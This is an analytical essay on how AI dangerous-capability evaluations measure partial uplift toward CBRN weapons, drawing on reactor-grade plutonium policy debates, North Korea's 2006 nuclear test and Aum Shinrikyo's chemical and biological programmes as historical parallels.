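# Evaluating partial AI uplift when a crude weapon would still do serious harm

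## What uplift evaluations measure and what "partial" can mean

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model has knowledge or skills that could help someone do serious harm. Developers, government institutes and outside researchers run these tests, and some of the most closely watched concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Companies and governments base their decisions about releasing a model partly on the results, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

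Many CBRN evaluations mainly measure whether a model would let someone fully succeed at a weapons task. Partial uplift can mean that a model helps with only part of the work, that an attempt gets further than it otherwise would have before stalling, or that a weapon works badly but still hurts people. Evaluators have no settled way of counting these cases, which matters most where a crude weapon would do serious harm.

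### Tests of models and tests of people

The cheapest evaluations test the model alone. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a marking scheme; in red-teaming, testers try to draw harmful material out of the model by any means they can think of. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that both omit the main concern, which is what people could do with the model's help. A red-team exercise typically ends when the harmful text appears, so it doesn't show whether a user could have acted on that text, or would have got as far with a search engine. They call for experiments with three conditions: people with ordinary tools, the model by itself, and people with the model. Comparing people with and without the model measures the gain. The model-only condition shows whether the people contributed anything or merely passed on the model's answer.

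In biology, there is a more practical reason for studying people. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that untrained people in a laboratory are more often stopped by a lack of skill than by a lack of knowledge. A model that does very well on exams might not help them overcome that lack of skill. But experiments with people take weeks or months to plan and run, and developers replace models faster than that, so tests of the model alone are still widely used.

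Neither sort of test measures risk directly. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, makes this point in *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026). The report separates evaluations of a model's capability, evaluations of its safeguards, and studies of how it changes human performance. To infer a change in biological risk from any of these, an analyst has to specify the attacker, the setting, and the route to harm. The analyst then needs evidence that the model eases a bottleneck on that route or makes the resulting harm worse. A trial that records only whether people finished a task can provide evidence about the bottleneck, but not about the severity of the harm.

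### Uplift over what, and for whom

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI model than without it. Someone who has already tried a task is no longer new to it, so researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model and compare the two groups. The meaning of the term varies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for such trials, lists some of its uses: RAND researchers apply it to any gain in human performance, the UK's AI safety institute has tied it to help for bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another.

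To apply the definition, evaluators must also specify the baseline, which is the set of tools that the comparison group may use. This is usually the internet without AI. Excluding AI is no longer easy, because search engines now have built-in AI and participants can use a chatbot at home. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, lists both as ways to spoil the comparison.

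Some developers instead compare a new model with existing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does this and judges the model's contribution to biological-weapons capability immaterial relative to those models. Both comparisons are legitimate, but the internet baseline shows what AI adds, while the open-weight baseline shows what one more release adds to the AI already in circulation. A series of models, each slightly better than the last, could pass the open-weight comparison every time while uplift over the internet baseline kept growing. One of the 16 practitioners interviewed for *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) called this a "boiling frog" problem.

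A novice is a person with little or no training in the relevant field, though studies again differ on who qualifies. Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited employees of a national laboratory who had never done wet-lab work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) relied on self-reported background and included 10 people from outside science and engineering and 47 from within those fields who could program. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a laboratory trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, half the participants came from biological fields. The participants in these studies stand in for attackers, and Paskov and colleagues warn that their motives and constraints differ systematically from those of a real adversary.

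The last basic term is the threat chain, the sequence of stages an attacker would have to complete. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline for developers, describes public harm as often the end of a chain of tasks, only some of which a model helps with. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) give the arithmetic in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. When every stage must succeed, the chance of completing the chain is the product of each stage's chance of success, given that all earlier stages succeeded. Three stages at even odds give one chance in eight. If any one stage is very unlikely to succeed, so is the whole chain, however much the model helps with the other stages.

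Carter Musheno, an intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), illustrates the same idea with a gate and a ladder in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, which CSIS published in 2026. The gate is the point past which a specified harm becomes feasible for a specified actor. The ladder is everything the actor can use to get there, such as expertise, money, materials and staff. A state or a trained expert starts with much of the ladder built, a novice starts with hardly any, and AI adds rungs. In this picture, capability is a distance that can't be measured until someone specifies both the harm and the actor. Musheno therefore recommends testing what novices, experts, organisations and states can each do with and without a model.

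In the CSIS account, the height of a gate represents how hard an outcome is to reach, not how severe it would be. A crude version of a weapon therefore has its own gate, probably a lower one, and an evaluator who has measured only the distance to the higher gate still doesn't know the distance to the lower one.

### Three things called partial

"Partial uplift" can mean help with only some stages of the threat chain. In this sense, the term describes the assistance and not the outcome, which also depends on what the attacker can do without help. A well-equipped group that needed help with only those stages might succeed fully, while a novice who couldn't complete any of the others would get nowhere.

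"Partial" can also mean that a person gets further through a task without finishing it. An unfinished attempt may do no harm, but it is still worth knowing about because someone who got further this time may finish a later attempt if they have more time or a better model.

"Partial uplift" can also refer to a degraded outcome, in which the person completes the attempt and the result falls well short of what they intended but still causes harm.

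Evidence for one of these is not evidence for another. Suppose a trial shows that people with AI get through more of the early stages. Only a count of completed attempts can show whether more of them also finish, because that depends on the later stages. This is why the conditional wording in the formula from Anterola and colleagues matters. People who got past an early obstacle with a model's help may be less able than those who got past it unaided. If so, they will fail more often at the next one, and the number who finish may hardly change even though the early progress was real. If the model is just as useful in the later stages, the number could rise sharply.

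Partial progress is an even weaker guide to degraded outcomes, since a person who stops two stages from the end has produced nothing, not even a crude result. A crude result may also come from an easier plan that the trial never included, rather than from a botched version of the ambitious one. Researchers have to narrow the options to make a study possible, and one of the practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues cautioned that finding no uplift on one pathway does not rule out uplift on others that were not studied.

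### Risk ratios and expected harm

Trials commonly report a risk ratio, which is the chance of an outcome in the group with AI divided by the chance of the same outcome in the comparison group. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio of 2 means the outcome was twice as likely with AI. The ratio depends on which outcome the researchers count, and it doesn't show how likely that outcome is in absolute terms. A rise from 1 in a million to 2 in a million also gives a ratio of 2.

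Vaccaro and colleagues propose a more general uplift ratio, performance with AI divided by performance without it, which works for both test scores and success rates. Readers can easily confuse a gain in one with a gain in the other. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes a table of earlier studies in which 57 novices show a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy on computer-based tasks, which does not mean that anyone became four times as likely to complete a threat chain. The ratio also has a zero denominator when nobody in the comparison group succeeds. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the resulting infinity as a sign of a wholly new capability. That seems hasty in a small trial, because a group of ten people who each have a one-in-ten chance of success will produce no successes about a third of the time.

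Expected harm accounts for severity by summing, over all possible outcomes, each outcome's probability times its harm. For a single route to harm, Anterola and colleagues write it as *N* × *P* × *h*, where *N* is the number of attempts in a year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the harm done by a success. A model can raise any of the three. The formula treats success as a single outcome, so an analyst who wants to include degraded outcomes has to add them separately, each with its own probability and harm.

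An invented example shows the difference this can make. Full success does 1,000 units of harm and a degraded outcome does 100.

| Result of one attempt | Harm (units) | Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Expected harm without AI | Expected harm with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full success | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Degraded outcome | 100 | 4 in 100 | 8 in 100 | 4 | 8 |
| No harm | 0 | 95 in 100 | 91 in 100 | 0 | 0 |
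| Total | | | | 14 | 18 |

An evaluator who records only full successes finds a risk ratio of 1 and reports no change. But expected harm has risen from 14 to 18, and all of the increase comes from the row the evaluator left out. These figures only illustrate the arithmetic and are not an estimate of any real risk or a proposed measure.

The result also depends heavily on the value of 100 assigned to a degraded outcome. If a degraded outcome were worth one unit, expected harm would have risen from 10.04 to 10.08, and the pass/fail result would have been a fair summary. Under a rule with a casualty floor (a minimum number of casualties before an event counts), the whole row could drop to zero.

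Counting degraded outcomes would not necessarily reveal the change either. With 100 people in each group, chance alone could easily produce a gap between 4 and 8. The median study among the 16 that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had 110 participants in total.

### The case for pass/fail tests, and against

Evaluators still have good reasons to like a pass/fail test. The result is easy to understand, since it is a count of how many people finished and how many did not. Researchers can also publicly register what will count as success and how they will analyse the data before they collect any, which makes it hard to reinterpret a result they dislike.

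That protection matters because a long task offers dozens of things to measure, and the group with AI will come out ahead on some of them by luck. With twenty unrelated measures, each carrying a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 64%. The *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore bar researchers from changing their measures mid-study and warn against hunting for new ones after the original measure shows nothing. A worried researcher may be tempted to point to whichever measure rose, while a developer with a release date may prefer whichever stayed flat.

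Hong and colleagues concede that a binary result does not capture partial progress, which they call a critical limitation when few people finish at all. Romero-Severson and colleagues reject the idea of uplift as "a single binary inference". They would measure success at several points along a task and derive the definition of uplift from an explicit but abstract description of the attacker. A yes or no after a set time may be enough for one attacker, while a graded measurement fits another better. They also argue that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for studies of this kind, which is harder to accept. Rich description is useful for working out how a model helps, but it offers little defence against mistaking luck for an effect, especially in a study as small as their own ten-person pilot.

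Specialists also disagree about which error is worse. Vaccaro and colleagues hold that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They therefore want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting an effect that matters at the conventional 5% significance level, with lenient corrections for testing many things at once. The *Principles and Guidelines* set a stricter level of 0.5% for new causal claims, arguing that false positives set bad precedents in a young field. They also tell researchers to treat statistical evidence as a matter of degree and to report the size of every effect. Partial uplift tends to produce modest gains on intermediate measures, which could count as a warning under the first standard but only as suggestive evidence under the second.

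Much of this dispute confuses fixing a test in advance with making it binary. Researchers can register a graded scale in advance as easily as a single pass/fail threshold. The weight to give a degraded outcome is harder to fix, because it depends on a judgement of severity that a trial using a harmless stand-in task cannot supply.

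## How nuclear analysts judged low-yield devices

Nuclear analysts worked on a version of this problem decades before anyone tested an AI model for dangerous capabilities. Nearly every reactor produces plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can separate from the spent fuel so that power companies can reuse it as fuel. Reactor-grade plutonium, the kind that comes from power stations, is less convenient for weapons than the weapons-grade plutonium that governments make for their arsenals. A bomb built with it could easily be a low-yield device, one that explodes with far less energy than intended. Since the 1970s, officials and engineers have argued over whether such material should count as weapons-usable.

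### From India's test to Carter's deferral

American planners originally expected to reprocess spent fuel routinely. In the early years of commercial nuclear power, they thought it essential to the fuel supply, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing*. A. David Rossin, a former president of the American Nuclear Society and a critic of the policy that followed, recalls in *U. S. Policy on Spent Fuel Reprocessing* that the conventional wisdom of the mid-1970s was that plutonium from commercial fuel could not be used in weapons. Weapons designers knew that almost any plutonium could explode, but the evidence was secret. The United States had set off a device containing reactor-grade plutonium in Nevada in 1962, but the government revealed this only in 1976, and only to a limited audience.

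In May 1974, India carried out a nuclear explosion, which it described as a step towards large construction projects. The countries that exported nuclear technology formed a secret group to discuss their sales. The United States put pressure on French and German deals that would have given enrichment or reprocessing facilities to Pakistan, South Korea, Taiwan and Brazil.

The United States was still debating reprocessing at home. According to an options paper held by the Ford Presidential Library, existing policy assumed that reprocessing would go ahead. The paper's four alternatives differed on how firmly to oppose reprocessing abroad, what the government should do about it at home, and whether the two policies had to match. They also differed on the importance of the breeder reactor, a planned type that would make more plutonium than it used. Five days before the 1976 election, President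 Ford delayed the opening of a new reprocessing plant until his government could settle the safeguards questions. On 7 April 1977, President Carter deferred commercial reprocessing indefinitely and hoped that other countries would do the same.

Albert Wohlstetter, a defence consultant, made an argument about warning time that reached the top of government. He argued that a state could make its other preparations in advance and divert civilian plutonium at the last moment, leaving other governments too little time for diplomacy. This argument doesn't depend on the resulting weapon being a good one.

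Carter convinced few of the countries he hoped to persuade. More than thirty nations searched for almost three years without finding a fuel cycle that would add nothing to the risk of proliferation. The Carter White House feared that a growing plutonium stockpile "would constitute a danger in itself", as the National Security Archive's *Japan Announces Policy Change on Plutonium Overhang* recounts, while Japan saw plutonium as its energy future and resented the American position. Twenty years later Spurgeon Keeny, in *Plutonium Reprocessing Twenty Years Experience (1977-1997)*, judged that events had dramatically vindicated the deferral, but Rossin judged that the United States had lost its technological lead and its influence with allies because of it.

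### The reasoning in the official assessments

*Management and Disposition of Excess Weapons Plutonium* (1994), a National Academy of Sciences report, is the fullest public statement of the official view. Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser to the first President Bush, had asked the Academy what to do with the plutonium from thousands of dismantled warheads. Its committee included Keeny and Michael May, a former director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory. Reactor-grade plutonium was a side issue, but the committee had to address it because civilian stocks of plutonium were several times larger than military ones and growing much faster.

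The committee accepted most of the engineers' objections to reactor-grade plutonium, which makes a weapon harder to build and a weakened explosion much more likely. These problems nearly rule out the material for a designer who needs a particular yield. The committee took them as evidence only about whether the weapon would perform as designed, and then asked how much damage it would do if it did not.

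Nuclear analysts looked at the lowest yield a crude device might produce. The National Academy of Sciences concluded that even in the worst case for the builder, a relatively simple device would have a yield of about one or a few kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT). Specialists call this the "fizzle yield". Because that name sounds harmless, the committee compared the yield with that of the Hiroshima bomb. A one-kiloton explosion would have a radius of destruction roughly one-third that of the Hiroshima weapon, which made it "a potentially fearsome explosive".

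Whether anyone would want such an unreliable weapon depends on who is building it. Three years later, the US Department of Energy's arms-control office addressed that question in *Nonproliferation and arms control assessment of weapons-usable fissile material storage* (1997), which was meant to help policymakers and the public choose among ways of storing and disposing of plutonium. Its section on plutonium grades, which also circulates separately as *Reactor-Grade and Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives*, sorts possible builders by skill. A state or group at the lowest level could expect the low-end result that the Academy had described, while the most advanced nuclear states could make weapons broadly comparable to those in their arsenals. The department concluded that reactor-grade plutonium is "weapons-usable, whether by unsophisticated proliferators or by advanced nuclear ...".

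Much of this argument depends on the minimum harm an explosion would do. If every explosion of this kind would do at least serious damage, an analyst doesn't have to estimate how likely each yield is, because the expected harm is at least the chance of an explosion multiplied by that minimum harm. The analyst still has to estimate the chance of an explosion. The National Academy of Sciences said that a simple device was within the reach of many nations and "possibly some subnational groups", but it didn't estimate how likely the latter was.

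The Academy also found that the difference in risk between weapons-grade and reactor-grade plutonium was small compared with the difference between separated plutonium of any grade and plutonium still in spent fuel. Someone who holds separated plutonium has already passed the main obstacle, so its grade matters less. This is why the committee wanted to make surplus weapons plutonium as hard to recover as the plutonium in ordinary spent fuel.

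The two assessments corroborate each other less than they appear to. The Department of Energy repeated much of the Academy's wording, including the Hiroshima comparison, and both assessments cite the same classified Livermore report. William Sutcliffe, one of that report's editors, had also advised the Academy's committee as an unpaid consultant. It seems fairer to count the assessments as one technical judgement that two official bodies endorsed. Outsiders can check only part of that judgement. In *Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Alexander DeVolpi complains that secrecy leaves the public with few releases and makes those few hard to sort through.

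### The safeguards rule

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had reached the same position before either assessment appeared. In 1990 its director general, Hans Blix, wrote that the agency considered plutonium of almost any composition usable in a nuclear explosive device. The one exception is a rare kind of plutonium that the Department of Energy also considered unrealistic for weapons. The anti-nuclear group WISE International quotes Blix as adding that there was "no debate on the matter" in the IAEA's safeguards department, which inspects civilian nuclear facilities and checks their material accounts to try to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons.

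The Australian Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Plutonium isotopics* describes the rule as a policy position, intended to reflect the theoretical possibility of building a device from any grade of plutonium, "albeit perhaps of unpredictable yield". The IAEA similarly defines the basic unit it uses to plan inspections as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making an explosive device "cannot be excluded". The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces that definition, which does not require that the device work well or that a military would want it.

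The rule is broad, but it doesn't ban everything it covers. A ban that broad would be hard to defend. *International Context*, a chapter of the National Academies' 1994 study, explains that the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets any member acquire and use separated plutonium for peaceful purposes, as long as members without nuclear weapons keep it under safeguards. Classifying the material as weapons-usable therefore subjects it to inspection. Carter's deferral was a much stronger response to the same premise. Someone could accept the inspections and still reject the deferral.

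A broad category can absorb the attention of inspectors who might have been more useful elsewhere. In the early 1990s the IAEA concentrated on the places that handled the most sensitive material, so it spent more than half of its safeguards budget on Germany, Canada and Japan. Meanwhile, Iraq ran a large secret weapons programme, mostly at sites it had never declared. But a narrower category that exempted reactor-grade plutonium would have released most of the plutonium the agency was watching, because, as the Australian Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade points out, most plutonium under safeguards is reactor-grade.

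Countries guarded civilian nuclear material less strictly than nuclear weapons and military stocks. A National Academy of Sciences committee found this defensible for spent fuel in its first decades outside the reactor, when its radioactivity makes it hard to steal, but thought the protection for separated plutonium was too weak.

### What the critics say, and the replies

Much of the disagreement has been over the meaning of "usable". DeVolpi, who has been reassessing the question since the late 1970s, writes that the dispute revolves around semantic differences. DeVolpi counts material as weapons material only if a country can make weapons from it, test them and produce them for its arsenal, and considers anything inferior already "effectively demilitarized". Official bodies have used much weaker definitions, which also differ from one another.

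| Who is using the word | What has to be true for plutonium to count |
|---|---|
| IAEA glossary, as reproduced by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center | Nobody can exclude the possibility of making an explosive device |
| Australian Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade | Someone could in theory build a device, perhaps with an unpredictable yield |
| Department of Energy, 1997 | Both unskilled and advanced builders could make a weapon |
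| DeVolpi | A country can manufacture, test and produce weapons for its military arsenal |

DeVolpi is right that people shift between these meanings. His criticism applies less to the 1997 assessment than to most, because it specifies which builders it means and claims that the most advanced of them could come close to a military standard. DeVolpi can answer that none has chosen to. But if the aim is to prevent harm, a definition based on arsenals leaves out the case that worried the Academy, in which someone uses a crude bomb once.

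One weakness of the predicted minimum yield is that it assumes a competent builder. The Academy's worst case accounts for yield lost because of the plutonium, but not for a builder's other mistakes, which could make the explosion smaller or prevent it. Even states can fall short, as North Korea's weak first test in 2006 showed. The assessments address this only in part. The Department of Energy tied the low-end yield to the least skilled builders it considered, but even they had mastered the technology behind the first nuclear weapons. Both assessments call the yield "assured", but that applies only to a team that can do the work. It is unclear how many such teams exist, and that number is the part of the problem that outside help, from an AI model or anyone else, could change.

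Rossin observes that plutonium is a minor part of the cost of a nuclear force, compared with the warheads, bases, bombers and missiles. A government spending that much has little reason to save money by using reactor-grade plutonium and accept a weapon it can't rely on. The historical record supports this. The Department of Energy acknowledged that every state to have built plutonium weapons had chosen weapons-grade material, and that in the 1980s the United States considered spending billions of dollars on a plant to upgrade reactor-grade plutonium.

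The department replied that a state or group without ready access to the better material might use the worse material instead, a possibility that "cannot be discounted". Rossin grants that such plutonium could produce an explosion "large enough to cause serious destruction", that efficiency and reliability have not always decided what governments do, and that terrorists would not share the safety standards of an industrial state. He doubts that terrorists would manage to build a bomb, and thinks they would be more likely to use stolen plutonium to cause panic. His main complaint is that Carter's advisers applied the same policy to industrial democracies, hostile states and terrorists, when the argument from reliability is strong for industrial democracies and weak for terrorists.

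Critics have also attacked the evidence from the 1962 test. Atomic Insights' *Proving a Negative* calls the claim built on it politically driven, and argues that most experts who might have disputed it still worked in the weapons establishment under professional restrictions. Rossin notes that the test had a small yield, used an experimental device instead of a bomb, and was meant to check physics parameters. These are fair limits on what one secret test can prove, but they weaken the 1994 assessment less, because the National Academy of Sciences based its low-end figure on calculations.

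A related criticism is that nobody plans to make the material people are worried about. The Science Council's *Bombs, Reprocessing, and Reactor Grade Plutonium* defended a reprocessing scheme that the US government announced in 2006, arguing that the scheme's plutonium would always be mixed with other elements and would be useless for weapons without further processing. It also called the wider fear of pure reactor-grade plutonium "overblown". The first point fits the Academy's reasoning better than the second. If the great divide is between separated plutonium and plutonium in spent fuel, it matters where a mixed product falls between them, and the Academy's test would be whether plutonium is as hard to recover from the mixed product as from spent fuel.

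The last objection, which Rossin makes, is that Carter closed off one route to a bomb when others were cheaper, more reliable and easier to hide. The National Academies accepted that technical barriers can't stop a determined state, but held that they make a weapons programme slower and more expensive, which sometimes gives diplomacy time to work. The two sides are fairly close on the facts, but they differ over how much a delay is worth if it means giving up a source of energy. The National Academy of Sciences considered the economic value of surplus plutonium small compared with the security stakes, while Rossin reports that the nuclear industry believed the extra risk from reprocessing mattered much less than the danger of war over energy.

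### The argument since 2024

The dispute has returned with renewed American interest in reprocessing. In April 2024, officials from five earlier administrations and other experts wrote to President Biden to oppose a pilot reprocessing plant planned by the company SHINE. They said the plant would increase the risks of proliferation and nuclear terrorism. In 2025, one signatory wrote in Scientific American that the United Kingdom had decided to dispose of its entire civilian plutonium stock as waste because nobody wanted it as fuel.

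The government moved the other way when President Trump signed an order on 23 May 2025 telling the energy secretary to stop diluting and disposing of surplus plutonium and to offer it to industry for fuel, as CSIS's *Pitting Nuclear Modernization Against Powering AI* explains. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (2025) notes that the orders issued that month also directed the Department of Energy to explore recycling and reprocessing. NTI's *Executive Orders Could Create Security and Proliferation Risks* had already warned that such steps would probably add to the world's stocks of "weapons-usable materials", a category from the 1990s that is still in use.

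Part of the current dispute is about a different material, surplus plutonium from the weapons programme. This plutonium is weapons-grade, and nobody disputes that it can be used in weapons. Kovac (2026) reported in *Trump plan to give start-ups plutonium harvested from Cold War–era nuclear weapons* that experts considered the plan risky and that the United States has no reactors of the type that could use such fuel. In June 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) said that its negotiations with industry were advanced and could turn a multibillion-dollar waste liability into "a national energy asset". The Academy had also favoured reactors as one of two promising ways to deal with surplus weapons plutonium, but it did so for security reasons and advised against making the energy value a central criterion.

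The old argument over plutonium from power stations continues. In *Reprocessing “not ready for primetime” and poses proliferation concerns, Roecker says*, Rorie interviewed Scott Roecker, a former director of the office for nuclear material removal at the US National Nuclear Security Administration. Roecker thinks the fuel recovered by reprocessing isn't worth the risk of someone stealing the plutonium for a weapon. The article describes that plutonium as "weapons-grade usable material", which conflates "weapons-grade" with "weapons-usable", two terms that the 1994 and 1997 assessments carefully distinguished.

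### Which steps carry over to other weapons

Evaluators of chemical or biological risk can also ask about performance and damage separately, because this first step in the Academy's argument doesn't depend on nuclear physics. They can also ask what the builder wants the weapon for. With any weapon, a government that wants a dependable arsenal will reject results that a small group bent on causing fear might accept. Evaluators who define success in an AI evaluation by a professional standard are in effect assuming that the attacker has the government's requirements.

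The worst-case step is much harder to transfer to chemical and biological weapons. Nuclear analysts could name a minimum level of damage because even a chain reaction that ends early releases enough energy to be destructive. Nothing in chemistry or biology guarantees a similar minimum, and a failed attempt may harm nobody. With an infectious disease, the harm also depends on how people and health services respond, which has little to do with how well the attacker worked. Without a minimum, an analyst has to estimate how likely each level of harm is, including none. Nuclear analysts never had to do that for explosions, so their assessments offer no guidance on it.

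The minimum also made the IAEA's broad category easier to justify. Almost everyone would call a one-kiloton explosion in a city a catastrophe, so it made sense to put the lowest and highest yields in the same class. If another weapon might cause only a handful of injuries, a rule that treated all attempts alike would group events of very different severity.

Safeguards also depend on a material that inspectors can measure and count. The National Academy of Sciences described limits on access to plutonium and highly enriched uranium as the primary technical barrier to nuclear weapons. An AI model's information and advice may help with other obstacles, but they don't give anyone plutonium. So although a low-yield device could do terrible harm, a model may not bring anyone much closer to building one. Biology may have no single material that plays the same role.

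The nuclear analysts asked what a builder could do with a given material, not how much any kind of help would add. Their comparison of the two gaps in risk comes closest to measuring uplift, since it shows that the quality of the plutonium matters less than having separated plutonium at all. A similar comparison for AI would distinguish help that gets people past the main obstacle from help that improves the result for people who would have got past it anyway. Both kinds of help could increase harm, but the Academy's finding that the first matters more is about plutonium, and evaluators would have to establish it separately for anything else.

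Analysts could compare a low-yield device with the Hiroshima bomb because explosions are similar enough for the effects of a known bomb to serve as a guide to a smaller one that nobody has used. Chemical and biological attacks vary far more, so anyone judging how much harm a crude one would do has to draw on actual attacks, including those that went badly for the attackers.

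## Real tests and attacks that fell short

An attempt to build or use a weapon can fail completely and hurt nobody, or it can partly fail and still do harm. There are a few well-documented examples of each, and several hundred other incidents that outsiders know much less about.

### North Korea's 2006 test

On 9 October 2006, North Korea announced that it had carried out its first nuclear test. Chinese officials later told Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, that North Korea had told China to expect a yield of about 4 kilotons. Hecker's *Report on North Korean Nuclear Program* (2006) put the actual yield between 0.2 and 1 kiloton, based on seismic measurements from around the world.

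Governments at first disagreed about the yield of North Korea's nuclear test. South Korea estimated half a kiloton, while the French and Australian figures were about 1 kiloton and Russia's defence minister reportedly said 5 to 15, according to Stanford University's *Technical Perspective on North Korea's Nuclear Test*, an interview with Hecker on the day of the test. To convert a seismic signal into a yield, scientists need to know the local geology, which outsiders didn't know exactly. Arms Control Wonk's *Garwin & Von Hippel on NORK Nuke Test* (2006) quotes two specialists whose estimates were still fairly close. Terry Wallace of Los Alamos was 90% confident that the yield was below 1 kiloton, and Lynn Sykes of Columbia University estimated 0.4 kilotons.

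The explosion was so small that some commentators wondered whether it was nuclear. American intelligence confirmed that it was a week later, when ODNI's *Statement by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence* (2006) reported radioactive debris in air samples and a yield of "less than a kiloton".

Many people called North Korea's nuclear test a failure because it reached at most a quarter of the announced yield. In *Did North Korea Successfully Conduct a Nuclear Test*, Kang and Hayes also compared it unfavorably with other countries' first tests, which ranged from about 9 kilotons for Pakistan to 60 for France, and treated North Korea as a country that had tested and failed.

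Hecker thought that label was premature. "I would not say that the test failed", he said, because nobody outside North Korea knew what the test was for. It was perhaps not very successful as a demonstration of power, but the engineers might have learned a great deal from it. He noted that India and Pakistan had each reported three explosions of less than a kiloton in 1998, and that outsiders still didn't know whether those devices had malfunctioned or were experiments. Chinese nuclear specialists told him that 1 kiloton was not bad for a first test that aimed for 4 kilotons, and called the test "successful, but not perfect". Hecker took this as a judgement of the technical result, not of whether a similar device would be useful as a weapon. North Korean officials called the test "fully successful", but they had obvious reasons to say so and did not let him meet the people who had designed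 the device.

These verdicts conflict less than they seem to because each uses a different standard, and none measures how much harm the device could have done. Asked about a 1-kiloton bomb in a city like Seoul, Hecker said it would kill many thousands of people at once and more later from radioactivity, but would not destroy the whole city. This matches the official view of low-yield devices. But a device in a test tunnel is still some way from a usable weapon, and Hecker considered it highly unlikely that this test had given North Korea enough confidence to put one on a missile.

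Other governments responded before they knew the yield. China condemned the test shortly after the announcement, according to Physics Today's *Did North Korea conduct a nuclear test*. The United Nations Security Council imposed sanctions on 14 October, two days before the United States publicly confirmed that the explosion was nuclear. By December, the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Test* (2006) had set out American options ranging from accepting North Korea as a nuclear power to military action. The Federation of American Scientists' *North Korea's Bomb* found the technical significance of the test "somewhat less than meets the eye" but its political and security implications "huge and almost entirely negative".

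In February 2007, North Korea and the five countries negotiating with it agreed on the first steps towards disarmament. Under terms recorded in the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons* (2007), North Korea would halt production at its main nuclear site and receive fuel oil. The agreement built on a joint statement from 2005, so the test alone doesn't explain it. Hecker dated the major threat to around 2003, when North Korea separated a large amount of plutonium. That fits the National Academy of Sciences' finding that whether a country has separated plutonium matters more than the plutonium's quality.

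North Korea tried again in May 2009, and ODNI's *Statement by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence* (2009) put the yield at "approximately a few kilotons". Four more tests followed, and American intelligence estimated the last of them, in 2017, at about 140 kilotons. Calling the 2006 test a failure would have been accurate about its yield but a poor guide to the programme. A state with its own territory, a large budget and years to spare can treat a weak result as a step towards a better one, but most other attackers are less able to do this.

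### Aum Shinrikyo's two programmes

Aum Shinrikyo, an apocalyptic Japanese sect, hoped to kill far more people than it did. On 20 March 1995, its members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground. The attack injured more than 5,500 people and eventually killed thirteen, according to Jean Pascal Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

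The attack failed to achieve what the sect intended. A threshold of a hundred deaths would exclude it, but a threshold of a hundred casualties, counting the injured, would easily include it.

The sect also had a biological weapons programme, which caused no known deaths. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* notes that writers have paid much less attention to this programme than to the chemical attacks, presumably in part because they had little information about it. The fullest account is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The researchers interviewed senior members of the sect, some of them on death row. They judged the biological programme a failure and the chemical programme more capable than the Tokyo attack alone would suggest.

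The same leaders, with the same money and willingness to kill, therefore failed completely with one kind of weapon and partly with the other. Comparing these two efforts is better than comparing two unrelated groups, since the organisation's motives and wealth were roughly constant. The comparison is still not controlled, because different people ran the technical work and the two tasks were not equally hard.

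The two failures also have different implications for uplift. In the chemical case, the sect was already causing harm, so any help that improved its results could have added victims. In the biological case, help with one obstacle might have removed the last one, or it might have changed nothing because another remained. Zero deaths could mean that a programme was hopeless or that it was one step short of working, and the thirteen deaths in a single chemical attack don't show how many a second attack would have caused.

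The organisational lessons are easier to apply elsewhere. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that Danzig stressed at the study's launch that biological work needs "a hands-on feel" acquired in a laboratory. Romero-Severson and colleagues made a similar point about novices. Danzig and colleagues also found that the sect's strict hierarchy made it easy to start and fund both programmes but distorted the leaders' view of how the work was going. Outside advice might not have helped much with that problem, or it might have given the leaders a more honest assessment than their followers did.

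The study also describes a group that made many errors and kept going. It compares the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, in which most pulls of the trigger do nothing and one is fatal. The comparison is useful because it treats failures and deaths as results of the same process. Nine harmless attempts are therefore weak evidence that the tenth would be harmless too, particularly if the group was learning as it went.

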